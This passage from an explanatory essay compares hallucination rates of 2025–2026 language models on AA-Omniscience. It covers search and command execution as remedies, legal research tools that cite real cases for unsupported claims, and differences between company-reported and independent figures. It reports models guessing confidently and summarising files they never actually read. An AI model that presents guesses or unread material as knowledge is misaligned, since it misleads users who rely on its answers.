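|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | about level, at 53% | 88% to 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | up 4 points | 92% to 51% |
| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.4% to 67.2% | 63.6% to 72.6% |

Google and OpenAI cut wrong guesses sharply without losing accuracy. Their new versions may still withhold some right answers, because knowing more could hide that loss. By contrast, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave, by calculation, about 1.8 percentage points more right answers than Fable 5 and 1.8 points more wrong ones, so its net score stayed level. Anthropic describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right and more wrong answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Whether that is a step backwards depends on how much worse a wrong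 answer is than no answer.

### Search, documentation and running the command

The remedies so far rely on what the model already contains. A chatbot with access to a computer could run "grep --sort=date" before recommending it. GNU grep would reject the option, and the error message would enter the context. The model might then try "--order-by=mtime" and get another error. But it could also run "grep --help", which prints the real options, and use that list instead of relying on its training.

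Running a command exposes only mistakes that cause an error. Suppose the model suggests piping grep's output to `sort`. The command runs, but it sorts the lines alphabetically, starting with the file names. If the log files have dates in their names, the output may even look right. Installing a package to check whether the model invented it is risky, since an attacker may have registered the name.

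Search helps most with the kind of fact that training covers badly. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-4o answered 90% of SimpleQA's questions correctly with web search, compared with 38% without it. These short questions suit a search engine well because someone had already found their answers online. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) tested commercial legal research tools that search a database of real cases before they answer. The tools still hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions. They sometimes cited real cases for claims that those cases do not support, which is harder to notice than an invented case.

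The document also has to reach the model. Hetzscholdt's essay describes uploads that fail without warning, scanned files that contain no readable text, and links behind a login page. In these cases the model receives little or nothing, with no error message, and may write a summary based on the file name and the user's request. The essay recommends that the software report what it read and that answers quote their source. Both recommendations are sensible because ordinary software can check them.

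These methods work only if people use them. Searching a legal database quickly exposes an invented court case, yet the number of documented court cases involving AI hallucinations had passed 2,000 by September 2026, up from 168 in July 2025, according to the same essay. Much of the rise may reflect wider use of AI and better record-keeping.

### Error rates in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, removing questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 open-answer questions in fields including law, health and software engineering. Most models score lower on it, so its results can't be compared with those from earlier in the year. The rise from GPT-6 Astra's rate of 51% in September to GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% in November therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse.

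The table combines data from the test's results page and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two entries were calculated from the published scores, which are rounded.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79%, the highest | about 57% (calculated) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | second to Fable 5.2 | 59% |
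| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | at most about 66% (calculated) | 4% |

Fable's rate follows from its net score of 67. If it got 79% of the questions right, it gave wrong answers to about 12%, which is 57% of the 21% it did not get right. The limit on Gemini's accuracy follows from the ranking. Gemini gave so few wrong answers that an accuracy above that limit would have put it among the three best net scores, all of which belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings.

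Fable's 57% rate covers only the questions it doesn't get right, and about seven in eight of the answers it gives are right. It is wrong on about 12% of all questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon on less than 5%. Fable and Astra know more than Gemini, but they guess on more than half of the questions they don't get right, while Gemini very rarely guesses. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, behind two Gemini 4 models, and it is so small that it presumably knows far less than any of the three models in the table.

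The better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable leads on the net score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer. A three-point penalty suits a user who wants answers only when they are at least 75% likely to be right. With that penalty, Fable would score 79 − 36 = 43, and a model with a hallucination rate of 4% would beat it if it got just over 49% of the questions right.

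Kalai and colleagues complained that the main leaderboards gave no credit for abstaining, and this has partly changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the firm's overall index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. But under this formula, a model's score can fall when it gets more questions right. Suppose Fable 5.2 turned one "I don't know" per hundred questions into a right answer. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its 12 wrong answers would be divided by 20 questions not answered correctly instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise to 60%. Its contribution to the index would fall from 10.04 points to 10.00. The net score does not have this flaw, because it would rise by one.

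Companies' own figures can differ widely from those of outside tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra to trace the hallucination rates listed there. On launch day, Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2%, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of performance, and it kept changing them afterwards. On Artificial Analysis's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 92%. OpenAI and Artificial Analysis were clearly measuring different things under the same name, so a hallucination rate means little unless readers know which questions were asked and what the denominator was.
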